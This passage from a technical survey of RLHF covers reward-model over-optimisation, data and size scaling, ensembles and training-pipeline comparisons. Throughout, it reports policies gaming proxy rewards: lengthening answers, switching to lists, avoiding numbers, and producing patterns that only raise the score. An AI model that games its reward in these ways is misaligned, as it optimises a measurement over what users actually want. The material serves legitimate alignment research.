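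The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling needs no measurement, because a simple formula gives it: log N − (N − 1)/N, with natural logarithms. For best-of-16 this is

log 16 − 15/16 = 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats,

so d is about 1.35 and the gain is 1.35α − 1.84β. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) How close this is to the maximum depends on the reward model. If the curve peaks at N = 1,000, where d is 2.43, best-of-16 already gives about 80% of the largest possible gain. If it peaks at N = 60,000, best-of-16 gives about 67%. It passes the peak only if α is less than 2.7 times β, which would take a poor reward model.

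The figure of 1.84 nats is an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is accurate only when the policy is unlikely to produce the same answer twice. If a model can answer only yes or no, with equal probability, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers it samples. The formula should be close for long written answers.

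Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a developer can't use KL divergence to compare how much the two methods have optimised against the reward model. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. They also found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

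Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, also over-optimise, and the reinforcement learning curve applies to them too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the same formula fitted them well. A quadratic curve in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fitted about equally well.

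### Reward model size, data and policy size

β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so size mainly affected how soon the gains stopped. Small changes in β can matter a lot. In a hypothetical case where α is 1 and a larger reward model lowers β from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from 7 nats to 20 and the maximum gain rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

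More comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that point they all improved, the larger ones generally faster. New comparisons helped much more than repeating old ones. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Going through the same 2,000 four times lowered it only to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

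Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons would resist over-optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. Their results weakly support this. If it is true, a developer can add either parameters or comparisons, whichever is cheaper, at least above the minimum of about 2,000 comparisons.

The size of the policy seemed to matter much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, in line with what Hou and colleagues later found on reasoning tasks. But both policies reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the larger policy did not over-optimise the proxy more than the smaller one.

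This comparison covered only two policy sizes, and other evidence is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier work in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more, ending with higher proxy rewards and lower true ones. It also cites the study of direct alignment methods, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. That study found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may break down for policies that are.

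They also used the reinforcement learning curve to estimate how much replacing the reward model during training would help. If the policy covers the same total distance in k equal rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh comparisons, the formula gives an extra gain of βd log k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and the researchers did not test it.

### How much more data can add

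Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They find that the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed to use.

Optimising a policy can be thought of as choosing the best of many random draws. If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of 10 random answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. The expected maximum of m answers grows roughly as √(2 log m), so each tenfold increase in m adds less than the one before.

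A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, and in this simplified model it gives no information about any others. No matter how a developer uses the data, the average result can't be better than the best of those 2M answers. Picking the best of N answers uses about log N nats of KL divergence, so a KL limit of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K answers. The smaller of 2M and e^K limits the gain.

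Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also show that some datasets and policies come within a constant factor of this bound, even when the labels contain random errors. It follows that a developer should increase K in line with log M. Ten times more comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, or roughly ten times as many candidates in best-of-N sampling.

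To test the formula, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, making 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold score it achieved on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. They repeated this with "tilting", which gives more weight to high-scoring answers among the 8,192 to approximate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

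The table shows how well a curve based on √log M fitted the results, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit. In the noisy tests, which covered only the two smaller proxies, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's choice.

| Proxy size | Exact labels, best-of-N | Exact labels, tilting | Noisy labels, best-of-N | Noisy labels, tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
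| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | 0.972 | 0.970 | – | – |

Curves in which the gain rises in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, with exact labels and best-of-N, their R² values were 0.57 and 0.80 respectively. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root. The researchers could not separate the two for the smallest proxy, but the square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better for the larger ones with exact labels. The results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. A high R² means only that the curve has the right shape, so the table doesn't show which proxy gained most.

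The largest dataset in the experiment was 500 times the size of the smallest. If K is not the limit and the gain is exactly proportional to √log M, this raises the attainable gain by a factor of

√(log 300,000 / log 600) = √(12.6 / 6.4) ≈ 1.40,

or about 40%. A further 40% would take some 60 billion comparisons. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the measured increase need not be 40%, and the full bound depends on p. If only 1% of answers were relevant to a given prompt, the bound would rise by about 84% over the same range.

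Best-of-16 has a KL budget of 1.84 nats, which is less than log 600 (6.4), so the KL budget is the limit even with only 600 comparisons. By this formula, more data would not raise the ceiling for best-of-16, though it may help a weak reward model get closer to it.

The proof assumes that the developer chose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so it doesn't cover methods like Skywork's search for pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong. Actively chosen comparisons might therefore do better than the formula allows. The 40% figure describes the effect of collecting more of the same kind of data, so it isn't a reason to avoid collecting better data.

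Two features of the experiment also limit what it shows about M. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They also did not train any policies, since both best-of-N and tilting choose among answers from a fixed model.

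### When an accurate reward model trains a policy slowly

More parameters or more data usually make a reward model more accurate, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the model's scores are. If a reward model ranks a policy's three most likely answers perfectly but scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the policy has very little to learn from. Another reward model might rank the best two answers in the wrong order but score both far above the worst, and the policy would quickly learn to avoid the worst one.

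In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this separation by the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own answers. They prove that when the variance is low, the policy improves slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks answers. The minimum time for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that time.

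They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own answers and comparisons between answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth proxy from the gold model by compressing its scores without changing their order. All the reward models used the same overall scale, so the differences in variance are not just differences in units. The table leaves out two intermediate mixtures.

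| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on stored answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model ranked every pair correctly but raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy worked better than training directly on the gold score. After one pass, the increase in gold score correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation comes from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate but slow to raise the gold score, so it doesn't mean that accuracy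 is generally harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Variance therefore seems to determine how fast a policy improves, while accuracy limits how much it can improve before over-optimisation sets in. A developer who stops training early, as many do, may get a better policy from a less accurate reward model whose scores for different answers are further apart. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) similarly reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones.

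Best-of-N sampling uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This may help explain why RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-16 results better than they predicted PPO results.

Variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's typical answers well and another's badly. Razin and colleagues trained several small policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance with every policy. It produced the largest increases in its own score, but not in the gold score. A general ranking of reward models can't account for these differences between policies, so a developer should test reward models on answers from the policy to be trained.

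### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can train several small reward models and combine their scores instead of training one larger model. If one of them wrongly gives an answer a high score, the others may not. Suppose five reward models score an answer at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0. The mean is 1.6, so the faulty 4.0 still raises the combined score. Taking the lowest score gives 0.9, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives about the same.

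Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final best-of-N results over a single proxy by about 30% when the labels were exact and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. In best-of-N sampling up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

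PPO still over-optimised against the ensembles, but less than against a single proxy reward model. Adding a small KL penalty stopped the over-optimisation with almost no loss in quality. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly reduced the policy's gains. Ensembles helped at every proxy size tested, from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, so their benefit adds to that of a larger reward model. Training them takes little compute because they need no new pretraining, but the developer has to run five models to score each answer.

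Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) got less encouraging results with real human comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, they pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, on both summaries and chat.

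This disagreement is useful in an ensemble. When the largest reward models were used to choose among sampled Reddit summaries, the chosen summaries had these average win rates against the supervised policy.

| Reward models used | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One | 85.3% |
| Five, from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five, each from a different pretraining run | 90.0% |

The best ensemble also takes the most compute, since it requires pretraining five networks. It still did not prevent over-optimisation when every member made the same mistake. In the chat experiment, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were in list form, but after reinforcement learning about half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. A policy trained to be factually accurate learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which leaves fewer chances for error.

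The type of error probably explains why the two studies disagree. Coste and colleagues added label errors at random, and these affect each reward model differently, so combining the models removes much of the harm. But when human raters tend to prefer longer summaries, their labels bias every model in the same direction. Neither a larger ensemble nor a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons can correct that.

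Other work has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one 1.3-billion-parameter network with three output layers and got gold scores similar to those of three separate models. But ensemble members that share a network are likely to share its mistakes. A comparison cited in *UMM-RM* (2025) found that ensembles with small trainable additions inside the network resisted over-optimisation better than those that differed only in the output layer.

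Newer designs try to make a single reward model harder to over-optimise. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates how reliable each score is and gives unreliable scores less influence in GRPO. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward from a small number of separate factors to reduce the influence of length and style. Both papers report less over-optimisation than with standard reward models in their own tests.

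### The gold model is not a person

All of the main experiments here used a model to measure true quality. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human comparisons but still used larger models to judge the policies. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. It omits the gap between the labels and what people actually want, for example when labellers choose answers that merely look right.

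Their riddle about holes and water shows how a gold model can misjudge answers. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave to "A sponge", a ranking few people would agree with. On a graph of gold scores, the pothole answer would appear as a recovery from over-optimisation.

Using a model as the standard probably makes over-optimisation look milder than it is, because a proxy and a gold model built from similar networks and data share some of their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when scores from a judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models showed less decline during reinforcement learning than scores from PaLM 2, which had not been trained on them. The general trends, such as the benefit of larger reward models and the diminishing returns to more data, are therefore more trustworthy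 than any estimate of how far a policy can safely be optimised. These experiments also treat their labels as correct, so they could not have detected a failure like the GPT-4o update, where OpenAI suspects that users' own ratings were part of the problem.

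## Data, algorithm and size varied within one training pipeline

Most of the experiments so far changed one or two factors, and each used its own models and tests, so it is hard to tell whether, for example, better comparisons help more than a better algorithm. A few studies changed several factors within one pipeline and measured the effects on the same benchmarks. Their results suggest that preference data matters more than the choice of algorithm or the size of the reward model. Policy size matters more than any of these for knowledge and problem-solving, but less than preference training for how much a judge likes the answers.

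### Four changes to one model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model already trained with supervised fine-tuning. They varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts that the policy answers during training. Each score below is an average over tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, coding, safety and instruction following.

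| Training | Average score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8 | – |
| DPO on the best preference data | 61.0 | +4.2 |
| PPO on the same data | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| The same, with a mixed set of prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

The first step is the largest, but it compares the best dataset with no preference training, so it overstates what a developer gains by replacing poor data with good. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, the collection of answers scored by GPT-4 that Hugging Face had used for Zephyr. High-quality data helped most with truthfulness and instruction following, where it raised scores by as much as 8 points. One of the paper's authors wrote in *RLHF roundup*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, that variants of the algorithm normally differ less than popular preference datasets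 do. He said the paper implies this finding rather than stating it directly.

PPO's lead over DPO reached 2.5 points in mathematics. The lead reflects a difference in data as well as algorithm, because only PPO learned from newly generated answers. It may also depend on the starting model. For a policy built on Llama 3, DPO did better according to the paper's text, but PPO is ahead in its results table.

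The larger reward model raised mathematics scores by up to 5 points and other scores very little. The average gain was 0.6 points, which is small enough that a repeat of the experiment might not reproduce it. Malik and colleagues similarly found with RewardBench 2 that reward models of quite different accuracy produced PPO policies that were almost equally good.

Changing the prompts had a large effect on one test but did not raise the average. When the researchers trained the policy on prompts chosen to resemble GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 62 on that test, compared with 46 after supervised fine-tuning. Part of that rise comes from PPO and the reward model, not from the choice of prompts. The mixed set of prompts, which was meant to help more broadly, slightly lowered the average. Choosing prompts can therefore help a lot when a developer has one task in mind, but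 may not help in building a general assistant.

### Reward models and samples

Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 models for their study of policies from 9 to 200 billion parameters. Most experiments used the smallest policy, a version of the open model GLM4-9B. They varied the size of the reward model, the algorithm and the number of answers the policy generated for each training prompt. They tested the trained models on competition mathematics (MATH), school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench) and general knowledge (MMLU). Before reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 50.7 on these tests.

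| Algorithm and reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 9 billion | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, 9 billion | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| PPO, 32 billion | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 32 billion | 53.6 | 53.9 |

The average scores of PPO and GRPO never differ by more than 0.3 points. This gap is smaller than the one between DPO and PPO in the other study, perhaps because PPO and GRPO both learn from new answers scored by the same reward model. But GRPO moved the policy further from its starting point and made its answers longer, while PPO tended to lower the MMLU score. In the run with the larger reward model and 16 answers, PPO lowered MMLU from 71.4 to 69.4, a small alignment tax that GRPO avoided.

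Using a reward model more than three times as large improved PPO's results by 1.2 points with four answers per prompt, but by only 0.6 with 16. Both gains were well below those from the same reward models in best-of-N sampling. The larger reward model could evidently identify better answers than the policy learned to produce, so Hou and colleagues see room for better training algorithms.

The ranking reversed on AlignBench, a Chinese test of how well models serve their users, from which the researchers had removed the mathematics and reasoning questions. The policy trained with the 9-billion-parameter reward model did clearly better, and raising the number of answers to 16 lowered the score significantly. The researchers suspect that the larger reward model had learned the noise in the preference data along with the preferences. Gao and colleagues saw no such problem with larger reward models,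 but their labels came from a model and so lacked the inconsistency of human judges. If the explanation is right, a developer with noisy comparisons would do better to clean them before training a larger reward model.

Using more prompts to train the policy also did little. The team had over 200,000 prompts, but most of the improvement came early in training. After that, the reward kept rising while the test scores hardly moved. More data helped the reward model, especially when the data was varied. For training sets of the same size, a reward model trained on solutions to many different mathematics questions was better than one trained on many solutions to fewer questions.

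The researchers also tried reward models trained on the individual steps of mathematical solutions. At every size, these chose better answers to mathematics problems than reward models trained only on final answers did. On subjects without step labels, the benefit was inconsistent. The step-trained model was better on programming and worse on science at 9 billion parameters, but worse on programming and better on science at 32 billion. Because of this, the researchers did not use step-trained reward models to train policies.

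### Whether larger policies really gain less

With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, reinforcement learning raised the average score on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench by 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy but only 1.9 points for the 200-billion-parameter policy. Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling, although the term usually means that larger models do worse, and nothing in the study suggests that the larger policy ended up below the smaller one. A developer choosing between the two trained models would presumably still pick the larger one.

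The large policy may have gained less because a stronger model has less room to improve. The small policy started at about 32% on these three tests, so its 4.4-point gain removed 6.5% of its failures. The large policy's 1.9-point gain would have removed the same share only if that policy had started at about 71%. That seems high for a 2024 model on tests this difficult, so limited room probably explains only part of the difference.

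The reward model's size doesn't seem to explain the rest, because the gains also shrank as policies grew when the team used a 200-billion-parameter reward model. Both reward models may have made the same errors, or the larger policies may already have learned most of what this training could add.

### One recipe at three sizes

The open *Tülu 3* recipe (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) allows a more detailed comparison of preference training with model size. The team applied the same stages to Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and published the scores after each stage. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The team shared several members with the group that had found PPO better than DPO, but chose DPO for its simplicity and lower cost.

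| Stage | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.6 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| After DPO | 64.7 | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 65.1 | 76.2 | 80.7 |

The largest model was evaluated on fewer tests, some with different settings, so its column isn't strictly comparable with the others. The later stages added 4.5 points to the smallest model's score, 3.6 to the middle one's and 3.2 to the largest one's. The decline resembles the one Hou and colleagues reported, but the objection that larger models have less room to improve holds here. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gains rise slightly with size, from 11% to 13% to 14%.

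Among models trained with supervised fine-tuning, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 12 points. On that trend, the 4.1 points that DPO added to the smallest model equal the gain from about doubling its size. This is far less than the hundredfold differences in size in the InstructGPT experiments, mainly because the tests differ. The next table lists the tests separately and gives DPO's model-size equivalent for each, using the formula from the first section.

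| Test | 8 billion, fine-tuned only | 8 billion, after DPO | 70 billion, fine-tuned only | Equivalent increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, corrected for length) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 26.3 | 27× |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.7 | 10× |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 3× |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 78.9 | 1.6× |
| PopQA (facts about less famous subjects) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 48.6 | 1× |

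In the AlpacaEval row, the 8-billion-parameter model after DPO did better than a model almost nine times its size that had gone through the same supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers did not claim a comparable result for InstructGPT. The scores are corrected for length, so the smaller model did not win simply by writing longer answers. However, a language model judged the answers, not people. The preference data also included answers from other language models, so part of the gain may come from those models.

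At the other end of the table, DPO added no factual knowledge, so the small model could not make up for the larger one's ability to answer many more questions about less famous subjects. Each factor in the table comes from only two model sizes, so the exact numbers mean little. Their order is more reliable, with the qualities that raters reward at one end and memorised knowledge at the other.

AlpacaEval improved so much that it distorts the averages. It accounts for about two fifths of DPO's average gain at 8 billion parameters, about half at 70 billion and nine tenths at 405 billion. DPO left the largest model's other scores almost unchanged on average, but lowered its MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9. The final stage, which rewarded correct mathematics directly, then raised the MATH score to 67.3.

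Preference training with DPO lowered the models' average score on six safety tests, from 93.1 to 87.2 for the smallest model, from 94.4 to 89.0 for the middle one and from 87.7 to 85.5 for the largest. A 4-point rise in the overall average can therefore hide a drop in safety, the part of the evaluation closest to alignment in the wider sense.

Model size made little difference to safety either. The finished models scored 85.5, 88.3 and 86.7, although the largest has 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. The training recipe made a much larger difference. Hermes 3, which Nous Research trained from the same Llama base as the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, scored 57.9 on the safety tests, 30 points below that model. Its developers may have wanted a model that refuses less, which would itself be a choice of method. Hermes 3's overall average was 68.5, compared with 76.2 for the 70-billion-parameter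 Tülu 3 and 65.1 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Lambert and colleagues had an advantage in these comparisons because they had tuned their recipe on the same tests. They also note that many of the lowest scores come from models that didn't follow the required answer format. The recipe varied somewhat across sizes because each model had its own mixture of preference data, built partly from answers by its own fine-tuned version.

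### Selecting prompts and adding prompts

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) tested the choice of prompts on a much larger scale in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They added about five million prompts, mostly from open sources, to their original one million and used PPO to train a policy of about 25 billion parameters on all of them. It scored 37.7 on their main set of tests, the same as a policy trained on the original million.

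To find out why, the team looked at the rewards. Their reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and gave a score above 0.5 if the policy's was better. For mathematics and similar tasks, the reference was a known solution. For other tasks, an ordinary reward model chose the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model as the reference. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read the answers and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained patterns that merely raised the score. This problem was more common and more severe in answers with higher scores.

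They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, adjusting for differences between subjects, and added these to the original million. They also began training with programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked by a program or against a known solution, and introduced the other tasks later. The table gives average scores on the harder of their two test sets.

| Training prompts | 25 billion | 150 billion | Gain from size |
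|---|---|---|---|
| Original million | 23.9 | 34.0 | 10.1 |
| Original and selected prompts, programming and mathematics first | 25.1 | 35.4 | 10.3 |

Human evaluators also preferred the larger model trained in the new way, scoring it 67.6 against 64.4. The overall difference was statistically significant, but among the separate skills, only the difference in science and mathematics was significant. For the larger model, selecting prompts produced most of the improvement in test scores, and the new order of tasks added only 0.3 points.

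When Shen and colleagues added the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of the lowest-scoring 10%, the results got worse. They conclude that good training prompts are scarce. But a prompt's value may depend on whether the reward model can tell good answers from bad ones, since even a well-written prompt does harm when it can't. Their comparison of reward signals is consistent with this. On tasks that a program could check, scores kept improving throughout training. With known solutions as references, scores rose until about step 2,800, and with the fine-tuned model's own best answers as references, only until about step 2,100.

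The reward model without known solutions also gave nearly equal scores to answers that differed in only a few words, even though a few words can decide whether a solution is correct. It gave clearly different scores to answers with very different wording. This resembles the finding by Razin and colleagues that a policy learns slowly when scores are close together.

The improvement of 1.2 to 1.4 points from selecting prompts is small compared with the 10 points from a sixfold increase in model size. On that trend, adding about a quarter more parameters would give the same improvement. But selecting prompts requires only a trial training run and some scoring, and the team skipped the trial for the larger model by reusing the selection made with the smaller one. Nearly all of the tests measured skills such as programming, knowledge and reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about whether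 prompt selection makes a model more honest or less harmful.

### Dividing a fixed budget

None of these studies held the total cost constant. A 70-billion-parameter reward model takes more compute than a smaller one, and a developer could have spent the difference on something else. In July 2026, Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, proposed treating this as one budget:

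total compute = sampling + updates + feedback.

Sampling is the compute used to write answers, updates are the compute used to change the policy's parameters, and feedback is the compute used to run a reward model. A larger policy needs more compute for both sampling and updates, so its size isn't a separate term. With the study's smallest compute budget, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters could have 65 update steps in one configuration, while a policy with 7 billion could have only about 14.

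The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They used GRPO with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they compared several kinds of reward, including simple rules such as whether the final answer was right. The reward that needed the most computation came from a separate 7-billion-parameter model that scored the steps of each solution.

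The best split of the compute budget depended on how the researchers measured performance. When they measured it by the reward used in training, the best runs with rule-based rewards used about 72% of their compute for updates, while the best runs with the 7-billion-parameter judge used about 44%. On two benchmarks of final answers, runs with many updates usually did best. When another model rated reasoning quality, an intermediate split did best for all three reward types tested this way.

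The first of these results seems to come mostly from the accounting. Running a network usually takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about 6. Wilhelm and Kao count an update with LoRA as about 85% of full training, or 5.1 operations. If the policy trains once on every token it writes, the share of updates with a free reward is

5.1 / (2 + 5.1) ≈ 0.72.

With a 3-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter judge that reads every answer, it is

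(5.1 × 3) / (2 × (3 + 7) + 5.1 × 3) ≈ 0.43.

These are almost exactly the reported shares, and they don't depend on how well any run performed. The researchers warn that the lower figure reflects how much compute the reward model uses, not that a policy with a better reward model needs less training. A reward model more than twice the size of the policy can take up a large part of the compute budget, and the other studies leave this out when they report that a larger reward model helps.

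The evidence for the other two results is thin. The best benchmark scores for the different rewards ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4%, and with 500 questions, a single score near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. When the researchers tried to predict a run's reward from its share of updates, no curve did better than always guessing the average. The study covers only mathematics and one family of models, and it repeats few runs with different random seeds. It gives developers a useful way to report costs but little guidance on how to divide a budget.

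### The factors side by side

The table collects the main changes in average scores. Each average covers a different set of tests.

| Factor | Change | Effect in points | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | None to DPO on the best dataset, 13 billion parameters | +4.2 | Ivison and colleagues |
| Preference training | None to DPO, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | +4.1, +3.6, +2.1 | Lambert and colleagues |
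| Algorithm | DPO to PPO | +1.2 | Ivison and colleagues |
| Algorithm | PPO to GRPO | −0.3 to +0.3 | Hou and colleagues |
| Reward model size | To 70 billion parameters | +0.6 | Ivison and colleagues |
| Reward model size | 9 to 32 billion parameters | +0.6 to +1.6 | Hou and colleagues |
| Answers per prompt | 4 to 16 | +0.1 to +1.1 | Hou and colleagues |
| Number of prompts | Five million more | 0 | Shen and colleagues |
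| Choice of prompts | Lowest-scoring tenth added, programming and mathematics first | +1.1 to +1.4 | Shen and colleagues |
| Policy size | 8 to 70 billion parameters | +12.0 | Lambert and colleagues |
| Policy size | 25 to 150 billion parameters | +10.1 to +12.0 | Shen and colleagues |

A developer can't predict the result of making every change by adding up the rows. The gains from some changes overlap. In the PPO runs by Hou and colleagues, the larger reward model added 1.2 points and the extra answers added 0.7, but the run with both gained only 1.3, not 1.9. Other changes may reinforce each other, as in the WorldPM experiments, where a larger reward model gained more from extra data than a small one.

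The order of the changes also affects how much each one appears to contribute. Ivison and colleagues measured the effect of a larger reward model after they had found good data and switched to PPO. With worse data, the larger model might have added more, because there was more left to improve, or less, because it would have learned the data's errors more thoroughly. Nobody has trained every combination, which would take 16 full runs for four factors with two settings each.

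The sizes of the steps being compared are also arbitrary. The policy-size rows cover six- to ninefold increases, which multiply the compute needed for every answer the model gives, while changing from DPO to PPO adds compute only during training. Because most of the tests measure ability, the averages also make model size look more important. If the factors were ranked by their effect on safety scores in the Tülu 3 results, the recipe would come first and the number of parameters close to last.

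## Collecting feedback before or during training

Developers can collect comparisons before training, using answers from a fixed model (offline feedback), or during training, using answers from the current policy (online feedback). In most of the experiments described so far, they collected all of them before training. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared the two approaches at Google DeepMind using a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Their best online method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. Every policy was about the same size, so the saving can't come from extra parameters.

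### Four methods at one model size

All four methods started from the same Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning and used the same 200,000 prompts, which covered tasks including writing, coding, mathematics and summarising. Each method sent the judge two answers per prompt and received the judge's choice, in batches of 64 comparisons.

| Method | Model that writes the answers | When the reward model and policy learn | Answers compared |
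|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after the last batch | Two at random |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | From scratch, after every 400 batches | Two at random |
| Online | The current policy | A little, after every batch | Two at random from 16 |
| Online with chosen comparisons | The current policy | A little, after every batch | The two from 16 whose comparison is most uncertain |

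With a period of 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, the periodic method trains both models about eight times to use all 200,000 prompts. Shorter periods give better results but require more retraining. The online methods avoid this retraining by adjusting the existing models instead of starting again.

In each round of online training, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the judge compares two answers per prompt. The reward model learns from the judge's choices. The policy then learns from the judged pair and from the answers with the highest and lowest reward scores. It also writes 16 answers to each of another 64 prompts and learns from those using only the reward model's scores, so each comparison supports more training than the judged pair alone would.

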